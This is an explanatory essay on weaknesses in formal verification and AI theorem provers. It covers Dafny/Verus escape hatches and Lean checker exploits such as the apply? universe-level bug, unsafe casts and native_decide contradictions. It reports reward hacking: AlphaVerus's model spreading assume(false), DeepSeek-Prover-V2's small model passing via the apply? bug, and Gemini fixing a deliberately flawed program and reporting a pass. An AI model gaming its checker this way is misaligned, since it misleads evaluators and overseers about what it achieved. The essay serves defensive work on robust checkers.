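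The other bug was a heap overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for it. It was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping, but it did not check that the sum fitted into 64 bits. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round from 2⁶⁴ + 23 to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes but allowed up to n bytes to be read into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to the nightly build of 11 April was affected, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan published the post.

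A crafted archive could trigger the overflow through the same unchecked size field that caused the denial of service. If the archive reader had checked the claimed size against the file size, it would have stopped both attacks on lean-zip, but the runtime would still have had the fault.

Many readers objected to the title. In the Hacker News discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (posted by bumbledraven), the user davesque expected an input that did not survive compression and decompression, but the post contains none. ctmnt pointed out that the runtime is separate from the kernel, which checks the proofs. Gopinathan replied that the whole compiled program is a fair target, because someone who loses their bitcoins to an overflow will not care that it was in the language runtime, especially if the software was advertised as bug-free.

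The objection is right that nobody refuted a theorem, and according to the post itself, both bugs lie outside what the proofs cover. Still, a contest that accepted a compression tool because of its round-trip theorem would have rewarded a program that a 156-byte file can crash. The organisers would have to specify how the program should handle malformed archives, and either trust the runtime or test it separately.

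Gopinathan considers the absence of memory errors in the application code the more remarkable result. Their absence is good evidence for writing such software in Lean but weaker evidence for the value of the proofs, because Lean protects ordinary code against most memory errors whether or not anyone proves theorems about it. The unverified archive reader also had no memory errors in its own code.

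### Telling the verifier not to check

lean-zip's proofs were complete as far as they went. But program verifiers, like Lean, have escape hatches. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs in the language Rust. In both, the programmer writes conditions and hints into the program, and the verifier hands the remaining proof work to an SMT solver, an automatic prover that can have bugs of its own. Their main escape hatches are these:

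- An `assume` statement makes the verifier treat a condition as true from that point on. After `assume false`, the verifier accepts everything that follows.
- In Dafny, the attribute `{:axiom}` marks an assumption or an unproved lemma as one that the programmer has accepted deliberately.
- An externally trusted body, which Verus marks with `external_body`, makes the verifier rely on a function's stated conditions without examining the code inside it.
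- Some settings allow a loop without a proof that it ends. A program that runs forever never returns a wrong result, so it satisfies any postcondition about results.

Here is the full sorting specification in Dafny, with a program that does not sort:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
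{
  assume {:axiom} false;
  r := [];
}
```

The two `ensures` lines are the postconditions, and the second requires a rearrangement. Programmers have good reasons to use `assume`, such as putting off a difficult step or finding out which condition the solver has trouble proving. Bursuc and colleagues use `assume` to mark the missing code in their Dafny tasks, as Lean users use `sorry`, and then check that the model has removed the `assume`.

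*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) measured what can happen without such a check. Its system had the language model Llama 3.1 70B translate Dafny programs into Verus. The system added translations that passed the verifier to a pool of examples and used examples from that pool to prompt the model in later rounds, without changing the model's weights.

Normally the system filtered the translations first. When the researchers switched the filters off and ran it on 100 programs, the model at first used `assume(false)` in only one. That program passed and became an example to imitate, and soon the model used the statement in every program. The number of verified translations kept rising while the number of correct ones levelled off. After `assume(false)` was blocked, the model wrote trivial specifications and used obscure debugging features, including one that permits infinite loops.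 The system kept showing the model whatever had passed, which can explain this behaviour without any intention to cheat.

AlphaVerus filtered its translations in three ways. It searched their text for known ways to bypass verification and for trivial preconditions. It asked a language model whether each translation matched the original program in intent and structure. It also had a model try to satisfy each new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array, and discarded the specification if the verifier accepted that program. The final collection contained 247 translated programs, from 562 originals, and 579 pairs of a flawed specification and a trivial program that satisfied it.

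By 2025, benchmark designs included such filters. Bursuc and colleagues told models not to use `assume` or similar shortcuts, and searched the answers for them with a script. They also stopped models from replacing a postcondition with `true`. They prepared for models opening a comment in one part of the answer and closing it in a later part, which would have commented out the specification in between, but no model tried this.

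### Benchmarks and their own specifications

Even when models can't bypass the proof, they can still benefit from weak specifications. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications for Lean, Dafny and Verus. Of the resulting tasks, 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny were solved by at least one of the models they tested. They checked a random sample of the successful answers by hand, five for each combination of language and source. Roughly 9% of the sample had met a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had met one that poorly translated the original.

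One Lean specification for the convolution of two lists of numbers constrained only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would pass. In another case, the Dafny source lacked the code for splitting text into lines. The model that translated it into Verus substituted a function that always returned the word "dummy", and defined every input as valid.

Bursuc and colleagues argue that these tasks are still perfectly valid, though not the ones originally intended. That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether models can satisfy a given formal specification. But the success rates then don't measure how often models produce the software somebody wanted. The sample, about 120 answers across sources of very different quality, is also too small to correct the rates.

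Other benchmarks make the model write the specification itself. A model that writes both the specification and the program could make the first a copy of the second, so the benchmark needs an independent standard. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, compare the model's specification with a reference written by people. Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, P′ and Q′ the model's versions, x the input and y the output. They require the following for every x and y:

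| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P(x) implies P′(x) | P′(x) implies P(x) |
| Postcondition | P(x) and Q′(x, y) imply Q(x, y) | P(x) and Q(x, y) imply Q′(x, y) |

A sound specification rejects every incorrect program, and a complete one accepts every correct program. For a sorting program, "the output is sorted" is complete but unsound, because it accepts a program that returns an empty list for [3, 1, 3]. A specification with a precondition that no input can satisfy is also unsound, because the program never has to handle the inputs that the reference allows.

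VERINA's scorer first uses an AI prover to try to prove or refute these implications, and runs tests if the prover fails. By this measure, OpenAI's o3, the best model Ye and colleagues tested in 2025, wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of the 189 tasks. It wrote correct code for 72.6% but proved that supplied code was correct for only 4.9%, with one attempt per task.

CLEVER uses a stricter test. The model must write a specification from the English description and prove it equivalent to a reference that it did not see while writing. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In 2025, the best systems completed all these steps for 1 of the 161 problems.

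A year later, the reference specifications proved to be a large part of the difficulty. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on the CLEVER benchmark and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 problems. Four more problems were infeasible because of faults in other fixed parts, and in 13 the English description allowed a sensible reading that differed from the reference. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted them all. The annotators had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification, and another 15 reviewing each other's work.

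The next table shows how many of the 161 problems each agent succeeded on in at least one of two runs. The middle column counts problems where the agent's specification was a defensible reading of the English.

| Agent's model | Defensible specification | Proved equivalent to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 158 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 |

The middle column is based on the agents' own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected only for Claude. The right-hand column is machine-checked, and all but one or two of each agent's problems in it were among the 80 whose references the audit had found sound. So agents mostly lost credit because of faulty references, when their specification was better than the official one, and seldom gained credit by repeating a reference's mistake.

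Asking Claude for several interpretations of the same English description hardly helped. It wrote 290 alternative specifications for the 105 problems on which its second run had failed, but could prove only 15 of these specifications equivalent to the reference. When Sosso and colleagues applied CLEVER's original criterion, the agents completed up to 59 problems. They completed up to 96.2% of the problems with sound premises.

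A model's specification can be proved equivalent to the reference specification even when the two describe unrelated tasks. This happens if no program can meet either one, or if every program meets both. Sosso and colleagues warn that the CLEVER benchmark's scoring accepts matches between specifications that no program can meet.

### Finding a weak specification before the contest

Hardware engineers met the same problem in the 1990s with model checking, which automatically examines every reachable state of a design. They might verify that every request on a circuit receives an acknowledgement. If a fault stops the circuit from ever issuing a request, the claim is vacuously true. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), by Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM, describes an automatic test for this. The test replaces part of the claim with something that should make it fail,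 such as "every request is followed by an impossible event". If the claim still passes, the original part made no difference. In the team's experience, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. The 20% figure is a rule of thumb, not a controlled count.

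The same idea applies to the sorting contest. Replacing the postcondition with `False` and trying to prove the theorem tests the precondition. If the proof succeeds, no input satisfies the precondition. Failure is weaker evidence than it is in model checking, because a prover in Lean may miss the contradiction. The test can also expose the empty-list program. Its output has no pairs of elements to compare, so it still passes if "is at most" is replaced with an impossible comparison. The test does not catch a program that always returns [1, 2], because its output contains a pair to compare and the pair is in order. Vacuity detection looks for written conditions that make no difference, so it cannot detect that a condition is missing.

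Tests can compare a specification with particular examples. One VERINA task is to remove the element at position k from a list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the postcondition must accept [1, 2, 4, 5] and reject these outputs:

- [1, 2, 4], which is too short;
- [2, 2, 4, 5], in which an element before the gap has changed;
- [1, 2, 4, 4], in which an element after the gap is wrong.

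Each wrong output violates a different clause of the reference specification, so a specification missing one of those clauses fails a test. Examples that the specification must accept are just as necessary. The valid input k = 4 exposes a precondition that is too strict, and the invalid input k = 5 exposes one that is too loose. A precondition that no input can satisfy fails on the first valid input.

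Tests cover only the chosen values, though. A VERINA task typically has 5 valid and 12 invalid ones. When a specification passes them all without a proof, the scorer reports only that the property might hold. Tools that generate test values automatically also miss a great deal. According to Sosso and colleagues, one study that used such tools flagged 18 of CLEVER's specifications, while their own audit flagged 80. To catch the problem in lean-zip, a test would have had to reveal that the specification ignored memory use, which a test made of inputs and outputs cannot do.

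Organisers can also write deliberately broken programs and check whether the specification excludes them. The table shows which of four programs satisfy each of three versions of the sorting specification.

| Program | Output for [3, 1, 3] | "Sorted" | "Sorted, same numbers" | "Sorted rearrangement" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | [] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Returns the input | [3, 1, 3] | rejects | rejects | rejects |
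| Drops duplicates | [1, 3] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Sorts correctly | [1, 3, 3] | accepts | accepts | accepts |

An impossible precondition would make every specification accept all four programs. The third AlphaVerus filter automates part of this method by having the model look for a trivial program that passes. If a broken program passes with a proof, the specification is too weak. But the verifier may reject a broken program because the proof was too hard to find, so it is safer to compute an output and show that it violates the postcondition.

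The method can expose only the mistakes that a person or model has put into a broken program. Suppose the task is to sort customer records by age. A program that meets a specification requiring only a sorted rearrangement may still change the order of two customers of the same age, which matters if the records were already in alphabetical order. None of the broken programs in the table would reveal this. Broken programs also don't show whether a specification is too strict. Checking that requires a variety of correct programs.

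A program broken on purpose to check a test must also be left unfixed. In the LessWrong post, engineers describe asking an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately flawed sorting program. The model corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported a pass.

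## The unfinished proofs of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that Lean 4.9 did not report

A prover can also win points on a correct formal statement without proving it. In spring 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced a few proofs with a step missing, and Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used to check them, did not report the gap.

The prover comes in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, reported that the large model had solved 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench. The best earlier result in their comparison was 8 of 644. They allowed 1,024 attempts per problem and ran each model in two modes, one that wrote out its reasoning first and one that went straight to the Lean code. These are the numbers of problems solved:

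| Model | Code only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 23 | 11 |
| 671B | 16 | 49 |

The 23 looks out of place. On ProofNet, with the same number of attempts, the small model without reasoning came last of the four. Here it beat the large model in the same mode and did twice as well as it did with reasoning. It solved thirteen problems that the large model had not, so Ren and colleagues gave a combined total of 62. They described this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and linked it to the model's frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat`, a library function that turns the size of a set into a natural number. The paper's appendix includes two of the proofs.

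In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, Jiang (2025) posted the result on a Lean forum on 30 April. The next day a reader, Wang Jingting, pointed out that both appendix proofs used the tactic `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute agreed that something looked wrong, since the proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

### How the gap disappeared

Someone who is stuck in a proof can type the `apply?` tactic, and Lean lists library lemmas that might help. If one of them completes the step, `apply?` uses it. Otherwise the tactic inserts a `sorry`, so the user gets no error about the unfinished step. Lean then normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`. Pietro Monticone confirmed that Lean 4.9.0 gives this warning for a "proof" of `False` that consists of `apply?` alone.

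The checking program for DeepSeek's previous prover relied on Lean's warnings. Huajian Xin, who had worked on both provers, believed the new one used the same program. If so, the program should have rejected a proof with a bare `apply?`.

A mistake involving universe levels let the proofs through. Lean sorts types into numbered levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes such as the set of all sets. A theorem about types at an arbitrary level has to declare that level as a parameter. `Cardinal.toNat` accepts cardinals (set sizes) from any level, so if a proof turns an ordinary number into a cardinal and back, the level is left undetermined. Lean adds a parameter for it, but the theorem's statement doesn't declare one, and this mismatch is an error.

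Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the fault to a few lines. In Lean versions up to 4.12, it works like this:

1. `apply?` cannot complete the step and inserts a special `sorry`, of the kind that Lean itself inserts after reporting an error.
2. The undeclared universe level causes an error. Lean abandons the theorem without storing it in the environment or sending it to the kernel.
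3. Lean doesn't print this error. It holds back messages about code that contains the special `sorry`, because the user has normally seen the original error already and doesn't need the follow-on ones. In this case there was no original error.
4. The usual warning about `sorry` doesn't appear either, because Lean issues it when it is about to store a theorem.

The file then builds without errors or warnings, although the theorem doesn't exist. A program that checks only for these messages counts the problem as solved.

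Participants in the forum first blamed the REPL, a program that passes code to Lean and returns its messages. Zhu ruled that out by running Lean's ordinary build, which did not report the `sorry` either. Participants also disagreed about whether the appendix proofs compiled. Monticone had found that the first would fail even with `sorry` in place of `apply?`. That fits the mechanism, because an ordinary `sorry` doesn't suppress messages, so the hidden error becomes visible. With `apply?` left in, Zhu got no errors or warnings from the first proof in Lean 4.9.0. He could not get the second to work as printed because its indentation was wrong, possibly because of typesetting.

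### The affected proofs and the corrected score

Forum users identified three false proofs. Two were the small model's proofs in the appendix, for problem A4 of the 2005 Putnam Competition and problem B4 of the 2007 competition. *LeanTree* (2025), a paper about a proof-search tool, also calls both incorrect. The third was for the miniF2F problem of showing that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 add up to at least n.

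The miniF2F proof relies on the well-known inequality that the average of m non-negative numbers is at least the m-th root of their product. The model stated the inequality, wrote `apply?` in place of its proof, and continued. Zhu noticed that the model had written the root as the power 1/m using natural-number division, the same mistake that made `mathd_algebra_275` vacuous. For m = 2, the exponent rounds down to 0. With the numbers ½ and ½, the inequality then becomes ½ ≥ 1, which is false, so the missing step could not have been proved.

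DeepSeek had published 439 miniF2F proofs, and a text search found `apply?` only in this one. The others passed SafeVerify, a tool that compares proofs with a reference file, although one needed a machine with more memory. The false proof was for a problem in the half of miniF2F that DeepSeek also used for training. It therefore did not change the prover's main result, 88.9% on the 244 test problems.

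The PutnamBench proofs took longer to check because DeepSeek had not published them. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, as saying that the forum discussion suggested they were "nonsense". This was wrong about the large model. DeepSeek sent its proofs to George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, and on 3 June he reported that the proofs for all 49 problems had passed SafeVerify. However, two of the formal statements contained slight mistakes that made them much too easy. After he sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, the verified count was 47 of 657, still a record by a wide margin. DeepSeek lost the two points because of the faulty statements, not because of `apply?`. A later paper, *Goedel-Prover-V2*, also gives DeepSeek's record as 47, and reports 86 for its own prover.

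The small model's 13 extra problems are more doubtful. In summer 2025, Ren and colleagues revised their paper and reduced the main score to 47. According to GasStationManager, the forum user who wrote SafeVerify, they also acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. Nobody in the thread established how many of the 13 were genuine. If none were, the small model's score without reasoning would fall from 23 to 10, which would remove its odd lead over the 11 problems solved with reasoning.

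The revised paper says that the large model's output did not show this behaviour. GasStationManager questioned that, because DeepSeek had removed the false miniF2F proof from its published set and lowered a figure in the large model's results from 18 to 17. But the small model may have written that proof too. The paper's first version credits 220 of the solutions in this half of miniF2F to a training process in which a 7B prover filled in the individual steps. The large model added only two, in a different category of problems. The ProofGate audit later examined 438 proofs, the number left after the removal, which probably explains why it found no `sorry`.

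### Which checks would have caught it

In a summary for DeepSeek, Rute went through the checks that the company could have run. In Lean 4.9.0, they give these results for a proof with this fault:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Building the project | no error, no warning about `sorry` |
| lean4checker alone | no fault found |
| Printing the theorem's axioms | "unknown constant" |
| Comparing with a reference file | theorem "not found in submission" |

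lean4checker rechecks only stored theorems, and Lean had not stored this one.

Printing the axioms would have exposed the fault, because the command looks up the theorem by name and reports that no such theorem exists. But a script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` would find nothing and let the proof pass. Rute therefore required both that the command print a list of axioms and that the list contain only the three standard ones.

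Early in the discussion, he had claimed that printing the axioms would have shown nothing suspicious. The confusion came from a second bug, which Zhu had found by accident while testing the miniF2F proof in a newer version. From version 4.19, Lean could enter a theorem in one of its records but not in the kernel's after an error about an undeclared universe level. The axiom command found the name in the first record, skipped the theorem because the kernel had no entry for it, and reported that it depended on no axioms. This bug did not affect DeepSeek, which used 4.9.0. The newer version did print the error, so building the project would have revealed the problem. Building does not catch the older bug, however, so Zhu recommended both building the project and printing the axioms.

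Comparing a submission with a reference file is more reliable because the reference file lists what the entrant has to prove. SafeVerify, which works much like Comparator, looks for each required theorem by name in the submission, so a theorem that Lean has silently dropped counts as missing. Rob Lewis's autograder for Lean homework makes a similar comparison. When Kim Morrison tried the autograder on a demonstration of the fault, it reported a missing theorem in Lean 4.9.0 and a `sorry` in 4.15.0.

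A newer version of Lean would also have given the warning. Lean 4.9 was about ten months old when the paper appeared, and Lean's developers had already fixed the fault in later releases. But a prover trained on an older version can write proofs that fail in a newer one. When a forum user ran the published miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19, 73 failed, mostly because library theorems had been renamed.

### Why Lean experts did not call it a soundness bug

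Rute at first called the problem a soundness bug, but Patrick Massot objected that the term refers specifically to the kernel. The kernel had not accepted anything false. Anyone who tried to use the missing theorem in a later proof would get an error, so the problem could not spread through a library as a false axiom can. Massot thought the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which had not checked that the kernel accepted the proof. Rute withdrew the term and settled on "bug in Lean".

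Massot's distinction matters to someone who builds on a theorem, because the next proof that refers to it will fail. In a contest, no later proof depends on the theorem, so the scorer awards the point based on the report alone. Massot was right about where to fix the problem, since a scorer can ask for positive evidence that Lean accepted the theorem. But even people who followed the usual practice of building the project and looking for warnings would have missed the fault.

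### When the checker supplies the reward

During reinforcement learning, the large model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each problem. Each proof received a reward of 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's training method compares the rewards for the same problem and makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring proofs. The small model went through the same stage.

Suppose that 31 of 32 attempts at a hard problem fail and the other passes by using `apply?` and an undeclared universe level. The average reward is 1/32. The false proof scores 31/32 above the average and each of the others 1/32 below it, so the training strongly favours the false proof. If all 32 attempts had failed, their scores would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from comparing them. A false proof can therefore have the most influence on problems that the model cannot solve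 properly. A bare `apply?` earns no reward because Lean reports its `sorry`, which would explain why the small model combined `apply?` with cardinals.

An earlier training stage could also have strengthened the habit. It added accepted proofs to the examples for the next round, so a false proof would have become an example to imitate, as `assume(false)` did in AlphaVerus.

Zhu thought that the combination was a coincidence until he saw that `Cardinal.toNat`, which the small model had used "completely out of the blue", helped to hide the error. Xin had not seen `apply?` in any proof by the previous prover, which also suggests that the model learned to use it during the new training. Still, Rute wondered why the model did not use the trick everywhere if it could solve anything. Leni Aniva guessed that DeepSeek had not trained the model long enough for the trick to dominate its proofs. The participants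 could not test that guess because they had no access to the training records. Rute suggested that the model may have treated the trick as an ordinary reasoning step.

GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, argued that a model will eventually find and use any flaw in the checker that supplies its reward, and that developers won't be notified. One proposed remedy was to include known false statements, or both a statement and its negation, among the training problems. A checker that accepts a proof of a false statement, or proofs of both a statement and its negation, must be faulty. But developers who discard every model caught this way might end up selecting models that avoid the traps. Rute added that a language model may not try to prove something obviously false.

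Another proposal was to have a second model read each proof without using Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both flagged the `apply?` line in the miniF2F proof. But they also rejected a valid proof whose tactics they could not follow. They would therefore be unreliable for deciding whether a proof is valid, though they might help select proofs for closer checking.

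Rute preferred to improve the checker. He proposed a fast version for training and a stricter one for every published result. DeepSeek has corrected its paper and its set of published proofs, and *LeanTree* bans `apply?` by default. That ban stops only this tactic from hiding a `sorry`. Checking that the finished file contains the required theorem would also catch other tricks that make Lean drop the theorem without an error.

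## Two fake proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem (2026)

DeepSeek's false proofs passed because Lean had dropped the theorem without reporting it. In two demonstrations in 2026, Lean instead stored Fermat's Last Theorem and marked it as proved, with a proof only a few lines long. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. It is true, but neither demonstration used any of the mathematics behind the real proof. Both derived a contradiction, which can be used to prove any statement, including that the theorem is false.

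### A number that was not a number

On 4 January, Hanson posted a proof that relied on the kernel's arithmetic (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). In Lean's logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Counting up to large numbers this way would be slow, so the kernel has built-in code that uses the computer's own arithmetic. This code assumes that its input is a natural number.

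Hanson's object was the integer −2³². He used an unsafe cast, which makes Lean treat an object in memory as if it had a different type, without converting it. Lean marks code that does this as `unsafe` and keeps it out of proofs, but a metaprogram can still run it. Hanson's metaprogram put the result of the cast into a new definition as an ordinary natural number, labelled the definition safe, and sent it to the kernel.

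The proof then compared this malformed number with 2⁶³ − 1, and the kernel accepted both of these claims:

1. The number is not at most 2⁶³ − 1.
2. The number is not greater than 2⁶³ − 1.

Every natural number is one or the other, so the claims contradict each other. The kernel had never checked that the object was a natural number.

Printing the axioms showed only `propext`, which is standard. No others appeared because the kernel had done both comparisons itself. The proof also passed lean4checker and SafeVerify. When Jason Rute asked whether it was a valid proof, Hanson replied that it was valid "in the same sense that missingno is a real pokemon", referring to a glitch in the early Pokémon games.

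### Compiled files and exported text

When Lean builds a file, it saves the result in a compiled `.olean` file so that other files can import it quickly. To import an `.olean` file, Lean maps it into memory and follows its pointers without validating them.

SafeVerify takes two compiled files, the organisers' and the entrant's. Before comparing the theorems and checking the axioms, it runs both files through the kernel again, as lean4checker does. Lean's developers call this step replay. A compiled file can store Hanson's malformed number exactly as it was in memory, so replay gave the kernel the same object and both comparisons succeeded again. lean4checker missed the fake proof for the same reason.

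Comparator stopped the proof because it reads a text version of the entrant's proof, which a separate program exports. In that text, the malformed number became 4294967296 (2³²). This is an ordinary number below 2⁶³ − 1, so the first claim is false and the kernel rejects the proof. Text is also safer because, according to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a 2026 LessWrong post, exported text contains no executable code, unlike compiled files.

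GasStationManager repaired SafeVerify about five and a half hours after Hanson's post. The program already had a rule against `unsafe` definitions, but it applied the rule after replay, which skips those definitions, so it found none. SafeVerify now looks for them before replay, so it finds the definition that performed the cast and rejects the entry. It still doesn't examine the number itself, and someone who wrote a malformed compiled file directly might not need an unsafe definition.

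Five days after his first proof, Hanson posted another in the forum thread about Fomin's theorem bounties. It passed both lean4checker and Nanoda, an external checker that reads exported text. The text format at the time put each theorem on its own line but allowed line breaks in names. Hanson put a line break in the name of a dummy definition, so that the part after the break looked like the record of another theorem. This false record had the same name as his version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it contained the statement and proof of a library theorem, that 0 is at most n. Nanoda accepted the duplicate and kept the later record, so it checked that 0 is at most n, while lean4checker read the compiled file and accepted the malformed number.

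Chris Bailey, who answered for Nanoda in the thread, denied that the checker had accepted a fake proof. He said it had verified a valid proof of a different statement and would print that statement on request. Hanson pointed out that Mathlib's automatic tests did not request this. A contest that compares the exported statement with its challenge file would detect the substitution. Lean's exporter was about to switch to JSON, a standard text format that marks line breaks inside names, and Hanson expected this to prevent the trick.

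### TheoremMarketplace

Hanson thought his first proof could in principle have claimed the bounties on TheoremMarketplace, the site where Fomin ran his smart contract. The site's first checker, in November 2024, pasted the entrant's proof under the statement, ran Lean, and looked for errors and `sorry`. Kim Morrison immediately asked for a bounty on `False`, so that people could demonstrate the checker's weaknesses, and Fomin posted one. According to GasStationManager, the forum's experts broke this checker and also the one he had written for a similar site. GasStationManager then wrote SafeVerify, which Fomin adopted about a week after announcing the project.

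Mario Carneiro had warned Fomin that putting money on proofs makes people think first about how to cheat. He said that code on a blockchain rewards anyone who finds a bug in it, and that Lean was not designed for security. He recommended simpler proof checkers such as Metamath or HOL Light. Fomin kept Lean because mathematicians were already using it, but stayed with play money because he was not confident the system was robust. On 28 December 2025, GasStationManager told Rute that he knew of no exploit against SafeVerify. Hanson posted one a week later. Fomin replied that he had already planned to replace SafeVerify with Comparator but had been busy.

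One of the site's bounties was for a false statement. Bolton Bailey had wanted a proof that π is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with whole-number coefficients, but he forgot to exclude the zero polynomial. Rute joked that at least nobody could lose play money on it. Bailey replied that with real money the bounty's creator would lose the stake anyway, because the contract had no way to return it. Rute's reassurance also holds only if the checker is sound, since a proof of `False` would have won this bounty too.

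Bailey had suggested a safeguard in 2024. The contract would hold every payout for about a week, and if anyone found a proof of `False` in that time, a group of trusted people would take control of the money.

### Whether the kernel should reject malformed input

GasStationManager thought the malformed number looked like a bug in Lean. He argued that if the kernel does its own fast arithmetic, its developers should either make that arithmetic robust or leave it to compiled code, which users already know they have to trust separately. He also objected that the metaprogram could use an unsafe function to build a definition and then label the definition safe. Hanson wondered whether the developers would want to check every declaration for malformed parts, since that might slow Lean down.

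Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, said in Hanson's thread that the natural numbers were a distraction from the real problem. Someone with enough skill could write a compiled file in which parts of a proof point to the wrong places in memory, and the kernel cannot guard against every bad pointer. The kernel also relies on a stored hash code, a kind of fingerprint, when it compares two expressions. Böving was almost willing to bet that somebody could build an expression with a false hash code.

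Böving described everyday Lean as a fast path that assumes its user is "kind and well intended". The kernel relies on every object having been built by Lean's normal operations, and it saves time by not checking this again. He conceded that Lean has severe, systemic problems against a hostile user, and that these are likely unfixable or very hard to fix. In his view, separate checkers exist for that situation. He suspected that a similar attack would work on Rocq.

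Vlad Tsyrklevich, another forum user, asked why anyone except AI companies should care whether somebody can fake a proof. He was more worried that opening another person's Lean file could compromise his computer. Böving answered that Comparator was meant for automated competitions, among other things, and that it also limits what an entry can do to the machine. He admitted that it was also partly marketing, because an official tool that rejects such tricks helps when someone claims online that Lean is deeply flawed.

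Böving is right that a check on numbers would have stopped Hanson's proof but not other malformed objects. But his position is demanding for organisers. Fomin had used a separate checker, written with hostile entries in mind, and it failed because it loaded the entrant's compiled file without validating its structure. To protect a contest, organisers need to rebuild the proof from a format that the checker can validate.

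### Native evaluation

During the argument, GasStationManager said that native evaluation would have handled the malformed number correctly. Fourteen minutes later, Hanson posted a version that used native evaluation to show that a number was both greater than 2⁶³ − 1 and less than 2⁶³. This time, the trick was visible in the axiom list.

People use native evaluation for proofs that consist largely of calculation. The tactic `decide` settles a claim by having Lean compute the answer within its logic, unfolding one definition after another. Mitra (2025) complained in *Proofs by computation* that this is inefficient, and impractical for some recursive functions. One alternative is to write a metaprogram that constructs each proof, but that takes a lot of work. It is quicker to use `native_decide`, which runs compiled code.

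This adds the compiler and much of Lean's library code to the trusted base. A Lean function can have two versions. The kernel and proofs use its logical definition, but a programmer can tell the compiler to use a different Lean function with the annotation `implemented_by`, or code from another language with `extern`. Lean doesn't require a proof that the two versions agree. Programmers use these annotations to make programs fast. For example, Lean defines strings logically as arrays of bytes, but compiled programs use optimised string operations and store each string's length.

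If they disagree on even one input, native evaluation can produce a contradiction. cmlsharp found a simple case in a function that can add up the elements of an array (*Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, 2025). The array was 1, 2, 3, and the function was set to stop at position 5, beyond the end.

1. The logical definition stops at the end of the array, so the kernel accepts that the sum is 6.
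2. The compiled version returns its starting value when the stopping position is too large, so native evaluation "proves" that the sum is 0.
3. Therefore 6 = 0, and everything else follows.

That disagreement was an accident, but an entrant can also create one on purpose, since anyone may use `implemented_by`. Hanson's shortest example defines a value as `true` and tells the compiler to use `false`. Carneiro (2023) pointed out in *soundness bug* that for anyone who relies on native evaluation, every `implemented_by` is effectively an axiom. A contest that allows native evaluation without restricting these annotations therefore lets entrants assume whatever they like. SafeVerify's documentation advises users to search the source code for such annotations, because they are hard to detect in compiled files.

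Native evaluation did not always appear in the axiom list. Carneiro's thread began with a function that drew a random byte and reported whether it was at least 128. He evaluated it twice, and if the first run gave "no" and the second "yes", which happened about a quarter of the time, he had a proof of `False` that depended on no axioms. Scott Morrison responded within hours by adding the `trustCompiler` axiom. He first stated it as `False`, and Carneiro soon noticed that "the robots" had discovered how effective it was. Morrison changed it to the harmless statement `True`, since the axiom only needed to appear in the list.

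*Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025) collects further examples. One read a counter that Lean uses to measure how much work it has done, so the same calculation gave different results at different times. Rute noted that a contest cannot rely on searching for the names of forbidden tactics, because Carneiro's example called the underlying function directly. Cameron Zwarich, a Lean developer, wanted to fix all the known faults in native evaluation. He planned to fix those that AI systems were likely to run into during reinforcement learning on Mathlib before those that only a deliberate attacker would use.

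### One axiom for each computation

The general axiom showed that a proof had used native evaluation somewhere, but not what that evaluation had computed. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) objected that using the axiom meant trusting an unlimited set of additions to the compiler, as well as the compiler itself. He considered the axiom pretty much useless except for checking that a proof did not depend on it.

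Breitner's *Heads up* (2026) announced a replacement in February. Previously, the kernel called the compiler's code while checking the proof. In the new system, the tactic runs the calculation first and, if the answer is `true`, adds an axiom that this particular calculation equals `true`. The axiom's name includes the theorem and the tactic that created it, and clicking on the name in the editor leads to the place in the proof where the axiom was added. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) lists the change in the release of 27 March.

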